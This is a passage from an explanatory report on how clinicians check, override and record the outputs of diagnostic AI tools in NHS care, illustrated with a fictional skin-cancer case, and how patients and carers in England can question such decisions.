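The real-world trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* seems more reassuring. It compared notes written by doctors with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers call compelling evidence that doctors were not adopting the chatbot's text directly. This is decent evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the doctors mostly agreed, so we can infer little from the result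 about whether the doctors would have noticed a wrong assessment.

Doctors defer to people as well as to machines. Sánchez describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount either way. Some apparent blind faith in AI probably reflects how busy people treat advice when they are unsure.

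### How expertise changes the check

More experienced readers did better in the mammography experiment, but even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the tool's suggestion was wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. Joan's GP is closer to a novice than to an expert in skin cancer.

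In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) studied how 16 clinicians in China used and questioned a tool called AICare. It estimated either a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year or the risk of a premature birth. It also showed how the risk had changed over time and which test results had most affected it, with a summary written by a language model. Each clinician judged five cases with AICare and five with an ordinary display of the record.

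In screen recordings of 12 participants, senior clinicians checked more than juniors did. They inspected individual points on the risk curve an average of 2.1 times, compared with 0.6 for juniors, and moved between the patient's history and current results 1.7 times, compared with 0.4. Seniors took slightly longer per case with AICare than without it (132 seconds vs. 114), while juniors took less time (75 vs. 111), though neither change was statistically significant. Zhu and colleagues call the seniors' checking "adversarial verification" and say the juniors used the system as a scaffold for their thinking.

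That contrast is plausible, but it rests on only three juniors. Zhu and colleagues define juniors as having up to five years' experience. All three seem to have come from one hospital, yet the list of participants shows only one person there with so little experience. The other two may have been nurses with more than ten years' experience, in which case the comparison is partly between doctors and nurses.

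The accuracy results are similarly fragile because Zhu and colleagues could compare accuracy for only eight clinicians. The five seniors went from 56% correct without AICare to 80% with it, while the three juniors went from 73% to 60%. With five cases each, the juniors' fall was two cases out of fifteen. Neither change was statistically significant, but confidence rose significantly across all 16 participants, from 3.3 to 3.7 out of 5. A tool that makes clinicians more confident without clearly making them more accurate could discourage them from reconsidering when a patient objects.

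The interviews are the most useful part of the study, because they show what made clinicians question an output. Usually the reason given for the output conflicted with their medical knowledge. One chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised a blood marker she thought was irrelevant in that context. Another noticed that the written summary flagged digestive disease although the record showed none. Sometimes the surprise was useful, as when a doctor who normally watched albumin and potassium saw that the system emphasised sodium and said she would look into the research. As with Joan's bleeding, there were also signs the system could not observe. A resident pointed to swelling and subtle changes in a patient's mental state.

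Zhu and colleagues report that clinicians also questioned the tool more in grey areas, where treatment was optional. Their evidence is largely interviews with four further participants in obstetrics, one of them a medical student and none with more than ten years' experience, which is thin support for a claim about experts. If the finding is right, a GP is less likely to question the tool for patients like Joan, because a GP who sees "low risk" beside an ordinary-looking patch does not think the case is a grey area.

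### Rejecting correct outputs

A clinician who distrusts every output will catch the tool's errors but lose most of its benefit. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the topic have found "algorithm aversion", a tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors. Experts have been found to check better, but some of the traits that help them catch bad advice may also lead them to override correct advice.

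The standard example is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which gave 50 doctors difficult written cases and randomly assigned half of them access to GPT-4, a model now long out of date. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone, when well prompted, scored 92%, so on these cases doctors would have done better by copying its answers than by using it as an aid.

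Under-reliance is one explanation. Goh and colleagues suggested that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. They also suggested that doctors may have written poor prompts and so never received the best answers. Sánchez points out that the trial tested neither explanation. If poor prompting was the cause, the doctors were not rejecting good advice.

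Ignoring a tool can also be reasonable. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed six clinicians who had used a tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians found the tool, made by the record-software company Epic, unhelpful, and some saw it as a competitor. Sánchez describes an independent evaluation of the Epic model across 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were right.

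Anyone who sees such alerts all day will learn to dismiss them. If clinicians dismissed nine in ten without looking, then out of every 100 alerts they would avoid about 79 false alarms and ignore about 11 of the 12 real cases. They would make far fewer errors than if they accepted every alert, but the result would be a disaster for those 11 patients. Clinicians need to dismiss only the false alarms, and a stream of mostly false alarms gives them very little help in telling which alerts are real.

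### Loss of skill

A clinician's independent view is only useful if the clinician is still good at forming one. The main evidence that AI erodes this ability comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI that marks possible growths on the screen raises this share. Sánchez reports that it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial of 685 patients.

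Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjustment for other factors.

Medical Economics treats this as an established pattern, but Sánchez calls it an early signal from a non-randomised study. The patients in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or detection may have been changing for seasonal or other reasons. Three months is too short to show that any loss lasts. His search found no other study that directly measured doctors' unassisted performance after they had used AI.

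These criticisms are fair, and the word "deskilling" may also be misleading. It seems unlikely that experienced doctors forgot within three months how to recognise an adenoma. They may have become less vigilant after getting used to a program that checked the images with them. If so, the loss might be easy to reverse, though a missed adenoma poses the same risk to the patient whatever the cause.

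The gain with AI in the earlier trial was larger than this loss without it, which is a decent argument for using AI in colonoscopy if it is always switched on. But it is a weaker reason to rely on doctors to catch the AI's misses, because finding a growth the program has not marked requires the ability that may be declining. Sánchez proposes that hospitals regularly test how well their doctors perform without AI, but admits that nobody yet knows how often they would need to test or how small a decline they could detect.

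### Training, warnings and judging first

The evidence that training helps clinicians catch a tool's mistakes is weak, so a hospital that relies on training alone is taking a risk. All the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, and many still made mistakes. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 60 doctors in the same country, has the same limitation, since it compared trained doctors with and without a language model.

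Dratsch suggested other safeguards, according to RSNA. A tool could show the probability of each output, and hospitals could make sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. Joan's GP would not have learned about the bleeding from that probability or any other confidence figure.

A warning about the particular case looks more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors planted in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation. For these ratings, the researchers averaged the ratings of three language models from different families. Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval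 1.4 to 13.9).

This study is the best evidence here for any remedy, because it gave doctors a specific reason for doubt and measured whether they reasoned better. But other models may spot a planted error more easily than a natural one. Models that all lack the same fact may also agree on the wrong answer, as with a second AI opinion on Joan's photograph, and the doctor will then see a green light.

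Testing a remedy on cases where half the advice is wrong can make it look helpful even if it would increase errors with a more accurate tool. Suppose a remedy makes clinicians more suspicious in general, so that they correct 70% of the tool's errors rather than 50%, but also wrongly override 6% of its correct outputs rather than 3%. When half the outputs are wrong, the clinicians' final error rate falls from 26.5% to 18%. When only 10% are wrong, it rises from 7.7% to 8.4%. The traffic light may avoid this problem because it directs suspicion at particular cases, but only a trial with a realistic error rate would show whether it does.

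A forced delay makes the clinician wait before she can accept an output. Zhu and colleagues recommend this general kind of "cognitive friction" to protect junior clinicians, but they did not test it. A delay gives the clinician time but nothing else she needs to check the output. A GP who waits thirty seconds after seeing "low risk" learns nothing new about the patch, and may well spend the time on her next patient's notes.

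A better idea is for doctors to judge the case before they see the tool's output, so that their judgment is independent of it. Sánchez recommends that doctors list the possible diagnoses before consulting a system and then investigate any disagreement, though he notes that nobody has evaluated the effect on diagnostic performance. The AICare study did not test this either, because the participants who worked without AI first did so on different cases. The likely drawback is that doctors become attached to their first answer and dismiss good advice, as may have happened in the GPT-4 trial. It would also take up some of the time that the tool was supposed to save.

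In a GP practice, a skin tool could withhold its result until the GP had recorded whether the patch had grown or bled and whether she would refer the patient on that basis. This would take perhaps a minute. Helen would have had the chance to mention the bleeding, and the GP would have recorded her own view before seeing "low risk".

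## What happens when clinician and tool disagree, or when no clinician looks

Suppose Joan's GP had asked about the patch, decided to refer her, and only then seen the tool's "low risk" result. The GP's decision would conflict with that result, and the practice would need a rule for what happens next. A service can use any of these rules, alone or together.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who decides | Main cost | Where it fails |
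|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clinician's word is final | The clinician doubts the output | The treating clinician | Almost nothing | Clinicians who defer to the tool never use it |
| A second clinician reads | Every case, or cases the tool selects | Both readers, if they agree | Another reading | Both can miss the same thing |
| A panel arbitrates | Readers disagree, or one wants more tests | Two or more experienced clinicians | Several people's time | Panels discard some correct flags |
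| Further tests decide | Doubt remains | Whoever interprets the test | Appointments, worry, sometimes a biopsy | Somebody has to order the right test |

Joan's actual GP agreed with the tool, so only a routine second reading would have helped her that day, and only if the second clinician had asked about the bleeding.

### Who has the last word

An override rule can treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Overriding "low risk" gives Joan an appointment she may not need, whereas overriding a flag may leave a cancer untreated. A cautious practice would therefore let either the GP or the tool refer a patient to a dermatologist, but require both to agree before sending her home. This would lead to more referrals, and the tool in the earlier example already flags 1,980 healthy people in 10,000.

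Germany's breast screening programme has tried something similar. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) describes a "safety net", an alert that appears when a radiologist has judged a mammogram normal but the tool rates it highly suspicious. The radiologist can accept or dismiss the alert. Among 260,739 women screened with AI, radiologists saw the alert 2,233 times and accepted it 1,077 times. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls for further tests and 204 cancer diagnoses, although a second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers without the alert.

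Radiologists also disagreed with the tool in the other direction, sending 8,032 examinations that it had tagged as normal to a consensus meeting. The programme recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. That is about 95 recalls per cancer, compared with fewer than 3 for the accepted alerts. If the tool's result had been final, the screening would have missed those 20 cancers, though a manager could reasonably ask whether this kind of disagreement is worth the effort.

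### A second reader

A second reader is most useful when unaware of the first reader's opinion. A survey of 49 UK screening units, presented at the *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, found that practice varied. The survey's organisers recommended "blinded" double reading, in which neither reader sees the other's opinion.

AI can be used to choose which mammograms get a second reader, as well as to replace that reader. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist read the mammograms that the tool scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. This reduced reading work by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after an all-clear, though the difference was not statistically significant. These results are reassuring about overall safety, but single reading changes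 what an individual woman can challenge. Most women in the AI group had only one human opinion on file, so no second radiologist could have disagreed with their all-clear.

### What panels throw away

When two NHS readers disagree about a mammogram, experienced colleagues arbitrate. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested how this process changes when a Google tool replaces the second reader. They took the records of 50,000 women from two London screening centres and excluded about 9%, mostly because the tool could not process their images. Pairs of readers, drawn from a group of 22, then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh, with no effect on any patient's care.

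Centre 1 arbitrated only when the readers disagreed, while centre 2 also arbitrated when both wanted to recall the woman. The share of cases needing arbitration rose from 3.9% to 9.4% at centre 1 and from 11.3% to 13.8% at centre 2. Warren and colleagues still estimate that reading time would fall by 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2, assuming that arbitrating a case takes five times as long as reading one. Their published counts seem to give a smaller but still large saving of about a third at each centre.

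Overall accuracy was no worse with the tool, by the study's preset margin, but the arbitration panels dismissed most of the tool's early warnings. With 39 months of follow-up, the researchers could see which women later developed cancer. Before arbitration, either the first reader or the tool had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers (those diagnosed between screening rounds) and 34.0% of the cancers found at the next round, compared with 15.4% and 12.8% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures fell to 8.8% and 8.1% with the tool, only slightly higher than the 5.9% and 5.5% for two human readers.

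In all, the panels overruled the tool on 93 women who had cancer or developed it within the follow-up period. They also overruled 2,307 of its 3,124 false alarms. Requiring panels to uphold every flag would therefore have meant recalling about 25 healthy women for each extra woman with cancer, compared with the usual 4 or so at these centres. Some of the 93 flags were also right by luck. Experts had marked where the cancer was in 84 of the women, and for 36 of these the tool had marked only the wrong places. So the panels were mostly doing their job well, though they did dismiss some correct flags.

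The panel may have overruled the tool in some cases because it saw no change since the woman's last mammogram. The tool does not use earlier mammograms, but three-quarters of the 93 women had them, compared with about half of all the cases arbitrated in the AI group.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, found the same reason at work in live NHS care. At NHS Grampian in Scotland, 10,889 women had ordinary double reading while a tool called Mia ran in the background. Staff saw its output only if it recommended recall after the human readers had cleared the woman. That happened 1,345 times, and a panel then looked again. It recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. Human arbitration had already cleared 4 of those 11 before anyone saw the tool's opinion.

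The panel recorded why it did not recall the 1,290 women. In 53.6% of cases, nothing notable had changed since an earlier mammogram, and in 30.2% the marked area looked benign. The panel took 30 seconds or less for 63% of reviews. These short reviews were not necessarily careless, since many false alarms are easy to recognise and 3 of the 11 cancers were found this way. The real test of the panel's decisions is how many of the 1,290 women develop cancer before their next screening, and that follow-up is not complete.

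The Grampian design is the best model here for handling disagreement, since the human readers commit to a decision before they see the tool's output. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar arrangement, in which two radiologists read without AI, then meet with a programme director to consider any case the tool scores 10. In Grampian, the extra review raised the number of recalls by 11.3% and the reading workload by 6%. Using the tool to replace some human readings could offset the added workload. De Vries and colleagues simulated a combined scheme in which the tool also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that a woman was clear. Human readings fell by 31% if one person arbitrated each extra case, but by only 19% if three did.

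### When further tests decide

Further tests are the best way to settle a serious disagreement, because neither a vote nor seniority shows whether someone has cancer. For Joan, that means a dermatologist's examination and, if needed, a biopsy. Of the 55 women the Grampian panel recalled for extra tests, 44 did not have cancer, a rate the centre was used to from routine screening.

A test can also settle a disagreement wrongly. A very early cancer may not show up on any test yet. Or the tool may mark the wrong part of the breast, and if the clinic examines only that part, the woman may go home with a second all-clear and find it harder to argue for a third examination. Whoever orders the test should therefore write down the question it is meant to answer. For example, "Changing, bleeding patch on left calf" gives the dermatologist more information than "AI query".

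### What the record must contain

Six items would let somebody review Joan's case a year later. The entries below are fictional.

| Item | Joan's record | What a reviewer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Output as shown | "Low risk", with no score on the GP's screen | Judge the GP on what she actually saw |
| Software version | 2.3 | Find the test results for that version |
| Threshold | 0.10, with a stored score of 0.07 | See how close the result was |
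| Input data | The original photograph; no history supplied | Check the picture and notice what was missing |
| Clinician's own view | None recorded before the output | See whether there was an independent check |
| Reason for accepting or overriding | "AI low risk, reassured" | Ask what else the GP considered |

A tool's results can differ substantially between software versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (2026) compared two versions of one mammography tool. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. If a service sent only the highest-scoring mammograms to a second reader, some women with cancer would get a second reading under one version but not the other.

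Hospitals using the same version of a tool can have different thresholds. Google chose a separate threshold for each London centre, using 10,000 cases from each. In Grampian, Mia's manufacturer advised resetting the thresholds before the evaluation began, but time and governance constraints prevented it, so the service used thresholds from an earlier study at the same site. Mia then recommended recall for 14.6% of women, up from 13.0% in that study. Chance and a change in the X-ray machines' software may both have contributed. Reviewers need to know about such changes, so the record should also identify the machine or camera.

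"Output as shown" matters because the stored output may contain more than the clinician saw. Google's tool drew boxes around suspicious areas but did not display its scores. It would be unfair to criticise a panel for ignoring a very high score it was never shown.

Existing systems keep uneven records. The national breast screening computer system holds each reader's decision, and readers may also write comments or draw the suspicious area on paper. For the London study, radiographers had to copy out the old forms by hand. For 25.6% of the women at centre 1 and 7.5% at centre 2, the forms gave the reader's opinion but not the location of the suspicious area. Nobody could tell from those forms whether two readers who both wanted a recall had been worried about the same spot. These were records of ordinary human reading in one of the best-organised parts of the NHS, so a GP practice with a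 new skin tool is unlikely to keep better ones without planning to. The government has so far chosen not to require medical software to log its outputs, so the practice would have to ask for a log when it buys the tool.

### Tools that clear patients on their own

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions for the NHS, and some hospitals have let it discharge patients without a dermatologist looking at the photographs. Using tools this way could free specialists for patients who need them, but it also removes the clinician's decision, which is normally the easiest thing to challenge.

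Suppose Joan's practice worked this way and she got "low risk" in a text message. There would be no GP's reasoning to question, but Helen could still challenge the photograph, the output, or the practice's decision to let software discharge people like her mother. (Data protection law has separate rules for decisions with no meaningful human involvement.)

A service can have clinicians recheck a random sample of the patients its tool has cleared, but if the samples are small, repeatedly finding no missed cancers is weak evidence that the tool is safe. In the earlier example, the tool cleared 7,925 people, 5 of whom had cancer. If a dermatologist rechecked one in 20 at random, there would be a 77% chance that the sample contained none of the five. If the tool got worse and missed ten cancers, the chance of finding none would still be 60%.

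Rechecking everyone whose score fell just below the threshold would probably find more missed cancers, because they should be more common there. To count the misses that matter, the service should also check whether the tool had cleared each patient later diagnosed with skin cancer, as the London researchers did with mammograms, although this is slow.

A service that uses software to discharge patients therefore needs to make it easy for them to reach a person. The message to Joan should say that software assessed the photograph, list the changes that make the result unreliable, and give a phone number for reaching a clinician who can book an appointment. She should not have to show that the tool was wrong to get an appointment. Such a service already needs clinicians for the patients its tool cannot assess. In Grampian, about one in ten mammogram examinations fell outside the tool's permitted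 use, and people had to read all of those.

### Asking clinicians to approve what a tool proposes

A compromise is to let the tool do the work and have a clinician sign it off. Shared CAIRE, a UK research project on how decision-support tools affect clinicians, tried this in simulated consultations. *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’* (Lawton, Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2025) reports the results.

In the study, 21 NHS clinicians each saw three cases, with actors playing most of the patients. The diabetes specialists decided whether to start insulin, and the obstetric doctors decided whether to advise a caesarean section. The "AI" was a mock-up with scripted answers, some of which contradicted clinical guidance or oversimplified the case. The researchers compared ordinary care with five kinds of tool. One gave only facts and risk figures, and others made a recommendation. Another talked to the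 patient in advance and agreed a plan, which the clinician could then approve or replace with a consultation.

Every clinician who was asked to approve such a plan called the patient in instead. One explained that she needed more information before deciding. This is good evidence that conscientious clinicians do not regard reading a transcript as a proper check. But it comes from only about ten cases, if one subtracts the 53 consultations with actors from the total of 63, and calling a patient in during a simulation takes no time from other patients. In a real clinic with 30 plans to approve in a morning, clinicians would either call patients in, so that the tool saved little time, or start approving plans without reviewing them.

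The clinicians also found it harder to disagree with the tool than surveys suggest. In an Alan Turing Institute survey of 929 doctors, cited by Lawton and colleagues, 54% said they would be confident to ignore an AI recommendation they disagreed with. In the simulations, one clinician said the tool "made me second guess myself quite a lot", and another felt under pressure to start insulin when she would otherwise have continued with changes to diet and exercise. Lawton and colleagues call the danger "algorithmic deference". It differs from automation bias in that the clinician thinks the tool is wrong but follows it anyway, perhaps because she expects to be blamed if she overrides it and the patient is harmed.

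Lawton and colleagues' main recommendation is that tools should give clinicians information without recommending what to do, at least until liability law changes. The clinicians generally preferred this version, but one of the strongest complaints about disagreeing with the tool is attributed to a consultation that used it. The doctor found disagreeing "unpleasant" and felt it had exposed her. A number alone can also put pressure on a clinician. If Joan's GP saw only "0.07", and the practice's policy was to refer at 0.10, the number would work as a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues warn healthcare providers against local protocols that turn information tools into recommenders.

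They are less persuasive about telling patients. They would let clinicians decide whether to mention the tool, partly because a patient who heard that the clinician and the tool disagreed might lose confidence. But a patient considering a second opinion would want to know about a disagreement. The clinicians did not mention the AI in 41 of the 53 consultations with actors. Most of the actors did not mind, though they had no illness to worry about. The National Commission expects that patients should know, which is a better position.

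### What the healthcare provider has to do

Much of this depends on how the hospital or practice prepares before using the tool on patients. It should first test the tool locally. For eight months, the South Birmingham screening service ran Mia silently beside normal double reading and reviewed cases where the tool and the readers disagreed, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). A silent run shows how much arbitration to expect without putting anyone at risk. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) points out that simulations may underestimate the amount of arbitration and that real data on disagreement are scarce.

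Local equipment is another reason to test. Siemens machines produced only 0.9% of the images used to train Google's tool, but they make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. The London study included only 35 women with cancer whose images came from Siemens machines. Sensitivity in this group was 5.7 percentage points lower with the tool than with two human readers. That difference could easily be chance, but a hospital that owns Siemens machines should still want to check whether it is real.

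The provider must also assess what could go wrong in the whole service, including the parts that contain no AI. An NHS standard, DCB0160, requires organisations in England that deploy health software to keep a log of hazards and appoint a clinician responsible for safety. A fault in Grampian is an example of what such a log should cover. An old coding error made sessions time out after 30 minutes of inactivity, so 4,992 women's images never reached the tool. The women came to no harm because two people read every mammogram anyway. In a service where the tool worked alone, the same fault could leave thousands of people with no reading, so somebody has to check that every patient who should have a result has one.

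Training should show staff cases where the tool fails. The London readers watched a 10-minute video and then worked through 100 cases that showed the tool's decision beside the true answer. Afterwards, more than half of those surveyed could name situations in which they thought the tool was unreliable, such as when earlier mammograms were available. Lawton and colleagues want manufacturers to explain a tool's purpose, limits and thresholds, and employers to give staff protected time to learn them. Staff also need time for checking. If a tool more than doubles the number of arbitrations, as at centre 1, panels will rush unless the provider adds the extra hours to the rota.

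Lawton and colleagues also ask providers to state in writing that they do not expect clinicians to defer to the tool. This would help, but if accepting "low risk" takes one click and overriding it requires a typed justification, a busy GP will still learn to accept. The practice could ask for a one-line reason in both cases. Joan's GP would then have had to write down why a patch she had barely looked at was safe.

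## How patients and carers can question a decision

Patients need to know that an AI tool was used before they can challenge its part in a decision. Even a well-kept record won't help them if they don't know it contains something to question.

### Who finds out that AI was used

The Patients Association, a charity, received 243 responses to a patient survey it ran for its submission to the MHRA's call for evidence on AI. According to Digital Health News' *Patients call for transparency around the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), 71% thought it very important for patients to be told about any use of AI in their treatment, and 49% believed it had been used in their own. Only 10% said they had been clearly informed, and 39% said nobody had informed them.

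The last two figures add up to 49%, so they probably describe only the people who believed AI had been used. If so, about one in five of them had clearly been told. But these people are a poor guide to patients in general. The article gives no sampling method, and anyone who answers a patient charity's questions about AI is probably interested in the subject. The survey also misses patients who didn't know software was involved, as Joan wouldn't have known if the nurse hadn't mentioned it.

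The National Commission's research was much larger, but its total of more than 12,000 people combines very different kinds of evidence. The call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents thought the current rules insufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). Anyone could respond, so the 73% reflects the views of people interested enough to reply and can't be applied to the general public.

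*The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care* (Thornton, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops run in spring 2026 by the Health Foundation, a charity and the Commission's research partner. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities*, the 78 participants broadly reflected the UK population. They put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. Workshops like these are useful for learning people's reasons once they have had time to think, but 78 people are too few to estimate national percentages.

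The Health Foundation surveyed 8,000 members of the public and about 2,000 NHS staff online between July and October 2025. Of the public, 38% thought AI would improve the quality of care and 19% thought it would make care worse, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Public back new NHS App functions, but many remain cautious about AI*. An online survey misses people who rarely use the internet, and they may be the patients least able to look up a tool or find a complaints form.

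### How much to tell patients

The Commission recommends a new "expectation to be informed", which the MHRA describes as a proportionate approach to telling patients about AI as it becomes more common in the NHS. Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* reported that patients could gain a "right to know". An expectation is weaker than a right, because Joan might not be able to enforce it if her practice ignored it. The government has accepted the recommendation, and a full implementation roadmap is due in spring 2027, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

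*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, proposes that clinicians should have to tell patients about AI once it goes from being a background tool to a "meaningful participant" in a diagnosis or treatment decision. The proposal builds on American informed consent law, which requires doctors to disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. Courts already treat it as relevant to the patient when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or an outside firm reads a scan. The article argues that if patients are entitled to know which person judged their case, they should also know when AI did. The proposed rule would not require a technical explanation, give patients a veto over AI, or guarantee them care without it.

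This is a good argument for telling Joan, whose GP read the tool's result before looking at her leg. It also avoids sending patients a notice about every program that sharpens a scan or books an appointment, which they would soon stop reading. But it is hard to tell when a tool becomes a meaningful participant. The same skin tool might barely influence one GP and determine another's decision, and GPs are unlikely to judge their own reliance on it accurately. A more workable test is whether the output could change the patient's diagnosis, treatment or place in a queue. This would cover a triage tool even if the clinician who reads the scan never thinks about the tool.

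Telling patients that AI is being used also has a drawback. Eastern Eye describes a University of Edinburgh study which found that people might be less willing to disclose sensitive information, such as a history of substance abuse, if they knew AI was processing their consultation. A patient who holds back might get worse care. This is a serious concern for software that processes audio from the whole appointment, but less so for a tool that analyses a photograph of a leg. Secrecy would be a bad solution in either case, because patients who found out later would have reason to hold back from then on.

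Patients who know that an AI tool was used also need to know what to do next. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England's health service, asks for clear information and "easy routes to raise concerns" in *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026). MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026) also promises stronger opportunities to raise concerns. Until those are in place, Helen has to use existing NHS routes, which were built for disputes about people rather than AI tools.

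### Helen's routes in England

| Route | Who must answer | How fast | Can they examine the tool's part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the clinician | The GP or a colleague | No fixed deadline, but often within days | They can see the photograph and result, though perhaps not the score |
| Seek a second opinion | Another GP or a dermatologist, once somebody agrees to arrange it | Days at the practice, often weeks at a hospital | Perhaps not, but they can examine the leg |
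| Decline the tool | The practice | No fixed deadline | No |
| Correct the record | The practice | Normally within a month | They can check the information about Joan, but not the model |
| Complain | The practice or the local NHS commissioner | Acknowledgement within three working days, but no fixed deadline for a full reply | Partly, and they may need the manufacturer's help |
| Go to the ombudsman | The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman | Usually only after a complaint, and then often months | Yes, because it can demand documents |

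Helen wants somebody to look at the patch, and a GP can do that without knowing the software's threshold. It therefore matters less that the people who can act fastest know least about the software.

**Asking the clinician.** Helen should start with what she saw and bring up the software later. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the NHS, has a checklist for GPs to use on suspicious pigmented patches. A change in size, an irregular shape and an irregular colour score 2 points each. A width of 7 mm or more, inflammation, oozing and a change in sensation score 1 each. NICE recommends an urgent suspected-cancer referral for a total of 3 or more. If Joan's patch is 8 mm wide, as in the earlier example, its growth and width score 3 even without the bleeding.

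Helen can ask for an examination without having to persuade the GP that the tool was wrong. She could write: "The patch on Mum's left calf has grown since the spring and it bled in August. Nobody asked about this. Please could a GP examine it and check it against the NICE criteria?" If she sends this through the practice's online form, she will have a dated copy. If the answer is still no, she can ask the GP to record the reason and say which changes would mean Joan should come back.

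**Getting a second opinion.** Ploug and Holm want patients to have a positive right to a second opinion on an AI diagnosis, but NHS patients in England have no legal right to one. They can ask, and doctors should respect the request, but someone has to agree to arrange it. The easiest option is to see another GP at the same practice. A dermatologist knows far more about skin than a GP, but patients normally need a referral to see one on the NHS. If the GP makes an urgent suspected-cancer referral, the NHS aims to diagnose cancer or rule it out within 28 days.

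Hospitals often ask dermatologists to assess skin patches from photographs. A dermatologist who received just the nurse's picture and the note "AI low risk" would lack the same history that the tool lacked. Helen should ask for the referral to mention the growth and bleeding, and for somebody to see Joan in person. She could also ask the second clinician to form a view before reading the tool's result, though she can't ensure that this happens.

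**Declining the tool.** If Joan had known about the software, she could have asked the nurse not to use it. Now that the GP has seen the "low risk" result, refusing would achieve little, but she could still ask for a fresh assessment that ignores it. It is unclear whether the practice would have to offer her one, and the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI does not settle this. It recommends making the use of machine learning part of informed consent and says that nobody should lose essential services for refusing, but it also notes that there is no precedent for asking patients to consent to the technology used in diagnosis. Joan is most likely to succeed if she asks for something the practice already does, such as an ordinary examination by a GP.

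If Joan's record doesn't mention growth or bleeding, she can ask the practice to add them. Data protection law normally gives the practice a month to respond to a request to correct or complete personal data. The practice can correct a wrong fact, such as a note that the patch was on the right leg, but it probably won't delete "low risk", because it is an accurate record of what the tool returned. She could ask for a note saying that she disputes the result and why.

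With this route, the practice can correct the record without anybody looking at Helen's leg, so she should ask for the correction and an appointment in the same message. The correction may still matter later, because the next GP to open the record, which previously showed only a reassuring result, will see that the patch was changing and had bled.

**Complaining.** Whoever handles a formal complaint must investigate it and reply. Under the NHS complaints rules for England, Helen can complain to the practice or to the integrated care board, the local body that commissions GP services, but she cannot take the same complaint to both. The deadline is normally 12 months after the event or after Joan became aware of it. The body handling the complaint must acknowledge it within three working days and offer to discuss how and by when it will deal with it. If it has not replied after six months,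 it must explain the delay in writing, unless both sides agreed to a longer period.

Six months is far too long to wait if Joan has a melanoma, so the complaint should accompany a request for an urgent appointment, never replace it. Unlike the quicker routes, a complaint offers a written account of what happened. Specific requests are harder to deflect than a complaint that the AI was wrong, so Helen should ask for the photograph, the stored score, the threshold and software version at the time, and the part of the manufacturer's instructions that covers bleeding patches.

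The practice may not have all of them. The NHS complaints rules do not normally apply to a manufacturer that only sells a tool, so Helen depends on the practice to ask and on the company to cooperate. The practice is also investigating its own decision to buy and use the tool, so the integrated care board may be the better place to complain about that decision, particularly if other practices in the area use the same software.

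If Joan is unhappy with the final reply to her complaint, she can take it to the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which is free to use and independent of the NHS. She normally has to complete the NHS complaints process first and contact the ombudsman within a year of learning of the problem. The ombudsman can take advice from clinicians and judge whether her care fell below the proper standard.

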